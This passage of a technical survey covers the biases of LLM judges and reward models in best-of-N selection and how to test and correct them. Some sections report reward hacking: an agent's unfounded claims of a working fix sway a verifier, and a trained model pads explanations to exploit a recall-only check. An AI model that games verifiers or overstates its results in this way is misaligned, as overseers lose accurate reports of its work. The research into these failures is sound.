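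The mean treats the two solutions equally in a single comparison. With many candidates it can still favor short ones, because an average of 5 scores varies twice as much as an average of 20, so the highest average usually belongs to a short solution. The mean can also reward padding. A solution with four steps scored 0.95 and one clear error scored 0.20 has a mean of 0.80. Adding fifteen trivial steps scored 0.95 raises the mean to 0.91, while the minimum stays at 0.20 and the product falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

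Penalizing extra steps is sometimes right. If each score were the true probability that its step is correct, and the steps were independent, the product of the scores would be the probability that the whole solution is correct, and longer solutions would be riskier. The penalty becomes a bias when the extra steps add no risk, for example when a writer splits one calculation into four lines and the verifier, which scores even plainly correct lines below 1, gives each line 0.95.

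The rule often matters less than this arithmetic suggests. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimum, mean, product and last step score on questions from 14 subjects and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. Candidates for the same question may have had similar numbers of steps, and a very low step score pulls down both the product and the minimum. The rule mattered more in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), an early training experiment in which rewarding the highest step score gave the best results on GSM8K but worse results than the baseline on MATH.

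Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step checking becomes less reliable as solutions get longer, whichever rule combines the scores, because each extra step is another chance for the verifier to err. Their generative process verifier also stopped at the first mistake it found, so it gave no credit to long solutions that corrected an earlier error. Process models did better than outcome models in mathematics, where people had labeled the steps. Across the 14 subjects, where a language model had supplied the labels, the conventional process model only matched the outcome model. The best verifier there was a generative one that judged each solution as a whole.

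### Wordier steps can score higher

A solution can also be longer because its individual steps are longer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened each step while keeping the number of steps the same. They either repeated the step's text or had a language model rewrite it in more words, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3% kept the original meaning. The process reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores, which is length bias in the strict sense because content and correctness stayed the same.

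The best-of-16 test used 500 MATH problems. The candidates for each problem were eight original solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a lengthened copy of each. Four process reward models chose from the same candidates, scoring each solution by its lowest step score.

| Process reward model | Accuracy of selected solutions | Average length of selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 46.4% | 459 |
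| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 49.0% | 547 |
| Model trained by Zheng and colleagues | 44.8% | 556 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 45.0% | 595 |

The most accurate model chose neither the shortest nor the longest solutions, so length alone is a poor guide to a verifier's quality. The pool is also artificial because half of it consists of padded copies, which give a length-biased verifier far more chances to choose a padded solution than ordinary candidates would.

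A verifier can reward wordy steps and, as a separate effect, penalize additional ones. It would then favor solutions that pack their reasoning into a few long steps. The correlation between score and total length might not reveal this preference, because the two effects can cancel.

### Learned rankers compared with running the tests

Running a program gives direct evidence of whether it works, but a large test suite can be slow. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a learned ranker instead. They trained reward models on programs labeled by whether they passed every test, then used them to rank programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of problems solved by the program that the larger of two rankers placed first out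 of 64. CodeContests consists of competition problems, and the other two sets ask for short Python functions.

| Selection method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent program | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.6% |
| Learned ranker | 6.4% | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| One test, then ranker | 16.9% | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

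The full test suite defines correctness here, so no method could score higher than the last row. Averaged over these sets and a fourth set of mathematics problems, the rankers were 9.55 times faster than the full suite and about 31% less accurate in relative terms. On HumanEval, the ranker did worse than choosing the program the generator wrote most often. The ranker's training data came from CodeContests and GSM8K, so HumanEval was out of distribution.

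On CodeContests, a single test improved the result far more than the learned ranker had. Orlanski and colleagues found that a syntax check mostly removed programs the ranker had already placed near the bottom, while the tests also removed many it had ranked much higher. These wrong programs were well-formed enough to earn good scores, but they failed the tests when run.

Real software issues usually come without such tests, so a system has to write its own. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sampled 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-Bench Verified from a model that resolved 34.4% of the issues with a single attempt. It trained one model to write tests and another to read each attempt and estimate the probability that it was correct. Selecting with the generated tests and the project's existing ones resolved 43.7% of issues, and selecting with the learned verifier resolved 42.8%.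 A selector that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would have resolved 64.4%.

The generated tests and the learned verifier failed for different reasons. Many of the tests passed on the original faulty code or failed on the correct repair. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the leading correct repair from the leading incorrect one, so ties were common. A few tests passed incorrect repairs and failed correct ones. The learned verifier rarely produced ties, but it gave some failed attempts high scores.

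Jain and colleagues combined the methods by dropping the attempts that the learned verifier ranked low, then adding its score to the number of tests each remaining attempt passed. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, it can only break ties. This raised the share of resolved issues to 51.0%. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining generated tests with written criteria.

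### The agent's own account of its work

The record of an agent's attempt contains its actions, the computer's responses and the agent's comments on its progress. These comments could enable judge hacking, because an agent can claim success whether or not its repair works.

Jain and colleagues trained versions of their verifier on different parts of the record of each attempt. The attempts selected using the full record resolved 42.8% of issues. This fell to 41.4% without the agent's comments and to 37.6% with only the final code change. They concluded that the verifier relied heavily on material other than the code change.

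They also examined one failed attempt that the verifier had marked as correct. The model's attention was highest on the agent's own claims, including "Great! The fix works" and a list in which it claimed to have covered the edge cases and kept the code backward compatible.

This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Removing the comments lowered performance by only 1.4 points, or 7 of the 500 issues, and the comments may contain real information, such as an honest report of a failed test. Attention to a passage doesn't prove that it determined the verdict. A direct test would keep the repair and the actions fixed, rewrite only the comments to sound more or less successful, and measure how much the score changed.

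LLM judges of agent runs can also detect a serious flaw and give it too little weight. Kwok and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. In the failed attempt, it built a new database and never compared the outputs on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this difference but treated it as minor in its analysis, using phrases such as "slightly cleaner". On a five-point scale, it gave the two attempts the same grade in 88 of 100 runs.

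With the finer, probability-weighted scale, the correct attempt won 77 of 100 runs. Averaging repeated grades helps when errors vary from run to run, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Over many pairs of attempts, averaging 16 grades on this scale instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

### Rewards for completeness and padding without extra words

With most learned judges, researchers can check the final answer but not every reason given for it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can check the reasons too. A rule set allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly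 which features determine each decision.

The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation includes). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score or a faulty version of it, and tracked the true score throughout, starting from 0.731. The table gives results from one run per verifier.

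| Verifier used in training | True score at the end | Features cited, start to end | Words, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 |
| LLM judge identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 70 to 51 |
| Checks only whether the reasons suffice | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 73 to 54 |
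| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 | 71 to 51 |

The model exploited the two verifiers that checked only for completeness. On the test decisions, the sufficiency check gave its explanations an average score of 0.940, against a true score of 0.667, and the recall check gave them 0.974, against 0.692. Another faulty verifier, which checked only the decision, soon gave almost every explanation full marks, leaving nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading by a verifier made training less effective but did not lead the model to cite more features.

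The verifier rewarded padding because adding irrelevant features to a complete explanation doesn't make it incomplete. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only two of them has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1, so its true score is 0.80. One that cites all three plus five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.375, so its true score is 0.55. A verifier that checks only recall scores the second higher. A model that can't reliably tell which features matter can therefore get a perfect score by citing nearly all of them. This bias would also mislead best-of-N selection, although Arunkumar and colleagues tested only training.

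The explanations got shorter as the padding increased, so a word-count check would have missed the padding. The earlier rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues had a similar flaw, because most of its criteria rewarded including something and few penalized errors or excess.

The LLM judge's good result comes from a single run in which the judge only had to identify the features that an explanation cited. That is weak evidence of how well LLM judges assess overall quality.

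The study is small. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, all the main experiments used one family of artificial rule sets, and the final scores come from 96 test decisions. Training on the sufficiency check also gave a lower true score than exact training in all ten further runs, which used different software and settings. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

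## Testing a judge before it is used to select

A judge with any of these faults can still pass the usual test, which reports a single figure for how well its scores agree with trusted reference labels over many answers. That figure can be high for reasons unrelated to selection. If 95% of the answers in a test set are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's recommendation to correct for the agreement expected by chance. But even a corrected figure rises when the judge can tell which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt.

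### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

Landesberg measured the size of this problem on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three from a 70-billion-parameter model and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100, and reference labels between 0 and 1 served as the measure of true quality. The correlation between grades and labels was 0.47 over all the answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the labels, so a judge could agree fairly well with the labels overall without ranking the four answers to each prompt well.

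To find out what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_perfect − Q_random),

where the three terms are the average true quality of the answers that the judge, a random pick and a perfect selector return. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance, 100% for a perfect one, and negative for one that does harm. In the wine-stain example, the judge picked an answer rated 7, a random pick averaged 6.5 and the best answer was rated 9, so recovery was 0.5/2.5, or 20%.

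GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

In the linear model used earlier for length bias, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation between score and quality at every N, because the judge's pick gains that correlation times m_N and the perfect pick gains m_N. The model therefore predicts a recovery of 27% here. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and it gave the same grade to both answers in 67% of same-prompt pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top grade, so the winner was a random pick among them.

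However, ties don't explain all of the judge's errors. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five grades per answer cut the share with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points.

Landesberg also compared five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
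| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks these judges in the same order as recovery, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. So overall correlation can be a reasonable way to rank judges on a fixed set of answers. But it is a poor guide to how much a given judge will improve selection, and it can change even when the judge's choices don't. When Landesberg rescaled the scores to match the labels better without changing their order, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery barely changed.

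Candidates that are easy to tell apart inflate all of these measures, including recovery. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. A useful test therefore needs candidates as similar to one another as those in actual use, which usually come from a single generator. Landesberg ran a small pilot of this kind, with four answers from one Llama model to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's grades had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference grades from GPT-5.2, but its recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is imprecise because the pilot used so few prompts.

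The test doesn't have to be very large. Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2%, with an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%, using labels for a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts. That interval is narrow enough to show that this judge was better than chance but far from perfect.

### Comparing answers in pairs

If a judge's grades often tie, asking it to compare two answers directly might help. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate grades to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery in this best-of-2 test rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the grades had tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison usually picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were right. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

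The advantage of pairwise comparison disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs of candidates for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% with comparisons, although the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. These samples are small, and pairwise comparison did better in an exploratory analysis of incomplete comparisons on 3,741 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above its 21.0% in the main test, so recovery figures from different experiments are not comparable. A developer who plans to use best-of-4 selection should test the judge on that task, with the prompt format the system will use.

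*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, also found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified run from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative. Some of this drop is expected because a larger group gives the judge more chances to err. A judge that wins each comparison 90% of the time, with independent errors, would beat all four alternatives 66% of the time and all seven 48% of the time.

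### Measuring length on the generator's own candidates

Recovery measures how well a judge selects but doesn't show which features mislead it. The simplest test for length is to sample candidates from the generator the system will use, score them, and calculate the within-prompt correlation between score and length. With 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, the average correlation would fall within about 0.04 of zero in 95% of tests if score and length were unrelated. The same data show how much longer the selected answer is than the average candidate. The correlation can also be calculated for other surface features, such as the number of list items or hedging phrases.

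This test needs no labels, but it can't show whether a judge rewards length itself or prefers longer answers because they are better. Truncated candidates can distort the result. Opposite effects on different prompts can also cancel out in the average correlation, so the spread across prompts matters too. A judge may not have a length bias at all. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's verdicts were more accurate on long answers than on short ones (72.8% against 63.7%), and length did not systematically bias its errors.

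### Rewriting answers to change only their length

To isolate the effect of length, a developer can lengthen or shorten answers without changing their content. The method of Reber and colleagues, which rewrites every answer twice, works like this for length:

1. Divide a sample of answers into long and short ones.
2. Have a language model shorten each long answer and lengthen each short one, with instructions to change nothing else.
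3. Have the model reverse the change, so that every answer has a rewritten long version and a rewritten short version.
4. Average the judge's score for the long version minus its score for the short version.

If the rewriter changed only length, an answer that it shortened and then lengthened should score about the same as the original. Reber and colleagues made the same comparison for rewrites that changed an answer's sentiment and found that the scores had shifted, so the rewriter must have changed something else too.

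Rewriting twice cancels such side effects provided that they are the same in both directions and their influence on the score does not depend on the feature under study. Correcting typos meets the first condition, because the model does it whether it is lengthening or shortening. The first condition fails if the model adds facts when lengthening and drops them when shortening, which is the most likely fault when the feature is length. Someone therefore has to compare the claims in the two versions, as Zheng and colleagues did by hand for 300 lengthened solutions. For mathematics and code, a program can at least check that the final answer or the test results are the same.

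The rewritten versions should also stay within the generator's range of lengths, since a judge may treat extreme lengths differently. Even then, the test measures only the size of the length effect, not how often it changes which response is selected.

### Comparing answers of equal length

Another approach uses unedited answers of known quality. The developer sorts pairs of candidates into three groups, according to whether the better answer is longer, shorter or about the same length, and calculates the judge's accuracy in each. If accuracy is much higher when the better answer is longer, the judge probably favors length. The quality gaps should be similar across the groups, because a larger gap makes the better answer easier to identify.

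Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares answers of similar length. The original benchmark compares every answer with one fixed reference answer, while theirs has reference answers of several lengths and uses the one closest in length to the answer under test. With this matching, the judge's win rates came within about a percentage point of those from human raters. Models trained on preference data still scored higher than they had before training, but the gain was smaller than on the original benchmark, so part of their apparent improvement had come from longer answers.

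Matching candidates by length discards pairs whose lengths differ greatly, including those with the unusually long candidates that a biased judge is most likely to select. It also doesn't control for other differences between candidates. In Zou and colleagues' study of image questions, most of the judges' preference for informative but wrong answers remained after matching for length.

### The length-controlled win rate

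AlpacaEval's own correction is statistical. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts on 805 prompts. In simplified notation, the probability that a model's answer beats the reference answer is

P(win) = σ(a + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + c·d_x).

Here a is the model's general advantage over the reference model, Δ is the length of its answer minus that of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of Δ. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, d_x is the difficulty of prompt x and c is how much that difficulty affects this model.

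After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero for every prompt and average the resulting probabilities. This estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference answers. Suppose a = −0.4, φ = 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The predicted chance of winning is 59%, and setting Δ to zero lowers it to 40%.

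Correcting for length made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Asking a GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose changed its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The leaderboard also listed one system, Samba-CoE-v0.2, with and without best-of-16 selection. Selection raised its raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, while its answers became 7% longer. By this measure, about three quarters of the gain from selection was not due to length.

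The length-controlled win rate has several limits as a test of selection:

- It adjusts a model's average result over many prompts. It doesn't reveal whether the judge picked the right candidate for any one of them.
- Setting Δ to zero also removes credit for useful information that takes more words. In the study by Hu and colleagues, this adjustment moved the judge's results further from the human ratings.
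- The regression can estimate φ reliably only if the model gives both long and short answers relative to the reference. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If selection nearly always returns longer answers, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation.
- A model's developer can exploit the correction by cutting its bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression blames the losses on their length. In one test, this gave GPT-4 outputs a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, although their raw win rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the figure to 12.2%.

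### Plotting length, score and quality against N

The most direct test is to run the selection at several values of N. The developer generates a pool of, say, 64 candidates per prompt and calculates the average length, judge score and true quality of the selected answer at each N. Reusing one pool for every N makes the comparison less noisy. If people have to rate quality, they need to rate only the selected answers, which means at most four per prompt for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

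The judge score always rises, so the useful curves are those for length and quality. If both rise, the judge may be biased, but selection is still worthwhile. If length rises while quality falls, length bias is the first explanation to check. If quality falls while length stays flat, the judge is probably rewarding another feature, and curves for formatting, stated confidence and agreement with the user help identify it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test set can certify a correction for bias, and they recommend running such tests with at least two generators.

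A curve averaged over prompts can rise even when quality falls on some of them, and it doesn't cover values of N larger than the pool. The greatest danger is measuring quality with a second judge that has the same bias. In the earlier linear model, when the judge gives length twice the weight of quality and longer candidates tend to be worse (b = 2 and ρ = −0.6), selecting from 64 candidates lowers true quality by 0.25 standard deviations. A second judge with the same weights and independent errors would score this as an improvement of 1.7 standard deviations, and one that gives length half as much weight as the first would still score it as an improvement of 1.1.

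Google recommends running at least two different models and comparing their assessments, according to Lagonsin. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they lack a bias many judges share. All five of Soumik's judges preferred markdown, for instance, and all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging. Answer keys, code execution and careful human ratings are safer measures of quality, though human raters can also favor length and confidence.

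### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 test

Public benchmarks take much less work than these tests because they come with answers and labels. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to produce most of the correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version in markdown. In one example, an early reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

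Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine accuracy figures. The Easy, Normal and Hard scores each average three of these figures and mix the effects of length and formatting. The individual figures can separate the two effects. Comparisons between concise and detailed plain-text answers test the effect of length, and comparisons between detailed answers with and without markdown test the effect of formatting. The concise versions are summaries that leave out some content, but a good judge should still score a correct summary above a detailed wrong answer.

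*RewardBench 2* is closer to best-of-N selection because the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four on most of its 1,865 prompts, where random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of its six subjects are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The judge must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets more credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. When that spread is large, something other than correctness determines which correct answer is selected.

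The top model in the published results, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) raised an LLM judge's result by up to 13.5 percentage points, to 85.8%, by averaging repeated scores and adding criteria for each kind of task.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts selection

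*RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to test whether its scores predict results in practice. Each model selected from 16 answers by the same small generator on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance after selection was 0.87. The scores were much worse at predicting the results of training a generator against the reward model.

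A correlation of 0.87 makes the benchmark useful for ruling out weak judges. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is weaker evidence for choosing between two models near the top. The experiment also stopped at N = 16, and Yano and colleagues found judge hacking at larger N in reward models that all ranked near the top of this benchmark.

The benchmark's candidates may also be easier to tell apart than those from a single generator, since they come from 20 models and some contain deliberate errors. When Landesberg tested best-of-4 selection with separate grades, recovery was 86.7% on a sample of RewardBench 2 prompts and 31.8% on a set of mathematics problems.

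Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same link under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn supplied the true scores while the other nine acted as judges, giving 90 pairs. Their measure of success has the same form as recovery: the gain from selecting with the judge divided by the gain from selecting with the true scores. The Spearman rank correlation between this measure and accuracy on the original RewardBench was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under training.

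A judge's benchmark accuracy predicted its selection results less well when the benchmark and the task differed. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with selection results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat correlated with those results at only 0.29. Accuracy was slightly more predictive with five answers per prompt than with two, but the difference was within the margin of error.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a judge's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading if those answers differ from the ones it will score. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from using answers by the same generator. The correlation was 0.64 with that generator's answers, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for the other sets. This seems to count against testing a judge on the generator's own candidates, but their reward models differed only in how many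 random label errors they had learned from, so none had the particular weakness for one generator's style that real judges have.

Accuracy also failed to predict how quality would change with N. Wen and colleagues plotted the true score of the selected answer for judges with similar accuracy. Quality hardly declined as selection became stronger when the true scores came from the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every judge when they came from a model trained with 15% of its labels reversed.

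## Taking length out of the judge or out of its scores

A developer who finds a length bias in a judge can correct its scores, retrain it, edit its internal activations or change its instructions. Most of these methods aim to make scores uncorrelated with length, which overcorrects when longer candidates really are better. A method can also remove the correlation across all prompts combined but leave, or even create, a length preference among the candidates for a single prompt.

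### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction replaces the score r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − α·L(y),

where L(y) is the length of the answer and α is a constant. The judge itself stays the same, so this amounts to adding a length term to the selection rule.

In the wine-stain example, the judge scored answer D (380 words) 0.6 points above answer B (140 words), which was better. D is 240 words longer, so B wins once α exceeds 0.0025 points per word. But if α exceeds 0.016, it is too large and selects A, the shortest answer, which the cleaners rated below both B and D.

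The right α also depends on the judge's scale. If another judge gave the same four answers scores ten times as large, α would have to be ten times as large. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the same α, 0.001 points per character, to eight reward models that they used to rank language models. The penalty usually brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and human voters, but it had no effect with one reward model and made the rankings from another clearly worse.

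### Fitting score against length and subtracting the fit

Huang and colleagues propose estimating the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(L(y)),

where r* is the score without the bias and b is a bonus that depends only on length. Their method, local regression, has four steps:

1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each.
2. At each length, fit a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight.
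3. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the line.
4. Subtract the fitted score at an answer's length from its actual score.

Each line covers only nearby lengths, so the bonus per word can change as answers get longer. The table applies an invented fit to the wine-stain answers.

| Candidate | Length in words | Judge score | Fitted score at this length | Corrected score |
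|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 140 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 210 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| D | 380 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

B now wins narrowly. D still scores well for its length, but B scores even better for its own.

The method needs no quality labels. A few hundred scored answers are enough, and fitting it to 300,000 takes 30 seconds on one processor. On the original RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection.

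They also used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained generators on these pairs. With a Llama-3-8B generator and the FsfairX reward model, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, with a win rate of 50.0%.

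### The cost of removing the whole correlation

Calibration assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. When longer answers are better, the fit includes some real quality, and subtracting the fit from the scores removes that quality.

Subtracting a fitted length trend from the scores can make selection worse, as the earlier linear model shows. The judge's score there is quality + 0.5 × length + noise. When length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, best-of-64 selection with this biased judge gains 1.77 standard deviations in quality. A regression of score on length among the candidates has a slope of 1.0, half from the judge's length bonus and half from the higher quality of longer answers. Subtracting the fit leaves quality − 0.5 × length + noise, and the gain drops to 1.33. Subtracting half the fit would remove exactly the bonus and give a gain of 1.66.

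Huang and colleagues do offer a constant for subtracting only part of the fit. But the scores alone can't show how much to subtract.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that calibration overcorrected the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on Easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer is correct, and rose from 50% to 80% on Hard pairs. Calibration had turned a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, and overall accuracy stayed at 71%. Calibration worked as intended on a second reward model, GRM, bringing accuracy to 70% on Easy pairs and 67% on Hard ones.

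### A second output that absorbs the length signal

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed how the reward model learns. They gave it two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal state. One produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. Training minimizes the usual ranking loss on their sum,

−log σ(r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected)),

plus the term

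|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where ρ is the correlation over a batch of training answers. This term reaches its minimum, −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it perfectly. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone.

The length head is useful because human preferences depend partly on length. With a single output, the ranking loss would push that output to track length while the correlation term pushed against it. Adding the length head as a second output gives the model a separate place to account for this part of the preferences.

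ODIN needs only ordinary preference data, but it can't separate length from quality when the data don't distinguish them. In the earlier example where every useful fact takes exactly 50 words, any score that counts facts also tracks length. The correlation term would then move all the credit for facts into the head that the developer discards.

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN by training generators against it. An LLM evaluator scored these generators higher than generators trained with a fixed length penalty at the same answer length.

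### Training against a fitted curve

A score can depend on length without being correlated with it. If scores rise with length and then fall, the two trends can cancel. Zhao and colleagues designed their method, FiMi-RM, to remove curved relations as well as straight ones. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length, so that its output f(L) correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
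3. Train the two models in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model minimizes the ranking loss plus |ρ(r, f(L))|, and the small network refits the curve to the changed scores.

They used 30,000 comparisons from a public dialogue dataset. The fitted curve began to level off at about 100 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM against ODIN and a fixed penalty in best-of-8 selection, using models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. GPT-4 compared each selected answer with an unselected answer from the same generator, so a random pick would win about half the time.

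| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate, Qwen | Tokens, Qwen | Length-controlled win rate, Gemma | Tokens, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% | 148 | 62.9% | 179 |
| Fixed penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 62.7% | 158 |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 63.5% | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 125 | 66.7% | 123 |

The uncorrected model already achieved most of the gain over a random pick. FiMi-RM added about four points and shortened the selected answers by 16% with Qwen and 31% with Gemma. The raw win rate, which isn't adjusted for length, also rose by two or three points, so the improvement doesn't depend on that adjustment. The difference between FiMi-RM and ODIN with Qwen could be due to chance, since a win rate near 70% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The test also stopped at N = 8, so it doesn't show whether either method prevents judge hacking with many more candidates.

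On held-out comparisons where people had preferred the longer answer, the Qwen version of FiMi-RM agreed with them 73.6% of the time, down from 80.7%. Where they had preferred the shorter answer, agreement rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8%.

### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a judge should not treat length the same way for every question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one. Their method, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third output, w(x), reads only the prompt and sets the weight of length:

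score = r_Q(x, y) + w(x)·r_L(x, y).

All the candidates for one prompt share the same weight w(x), so this weight determines how much better a shorter candidate must be to beat a longer one. The model learns it from ordinary comparisons, without labels for how much detail a question needs.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on web questions with human labels. They divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" based on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

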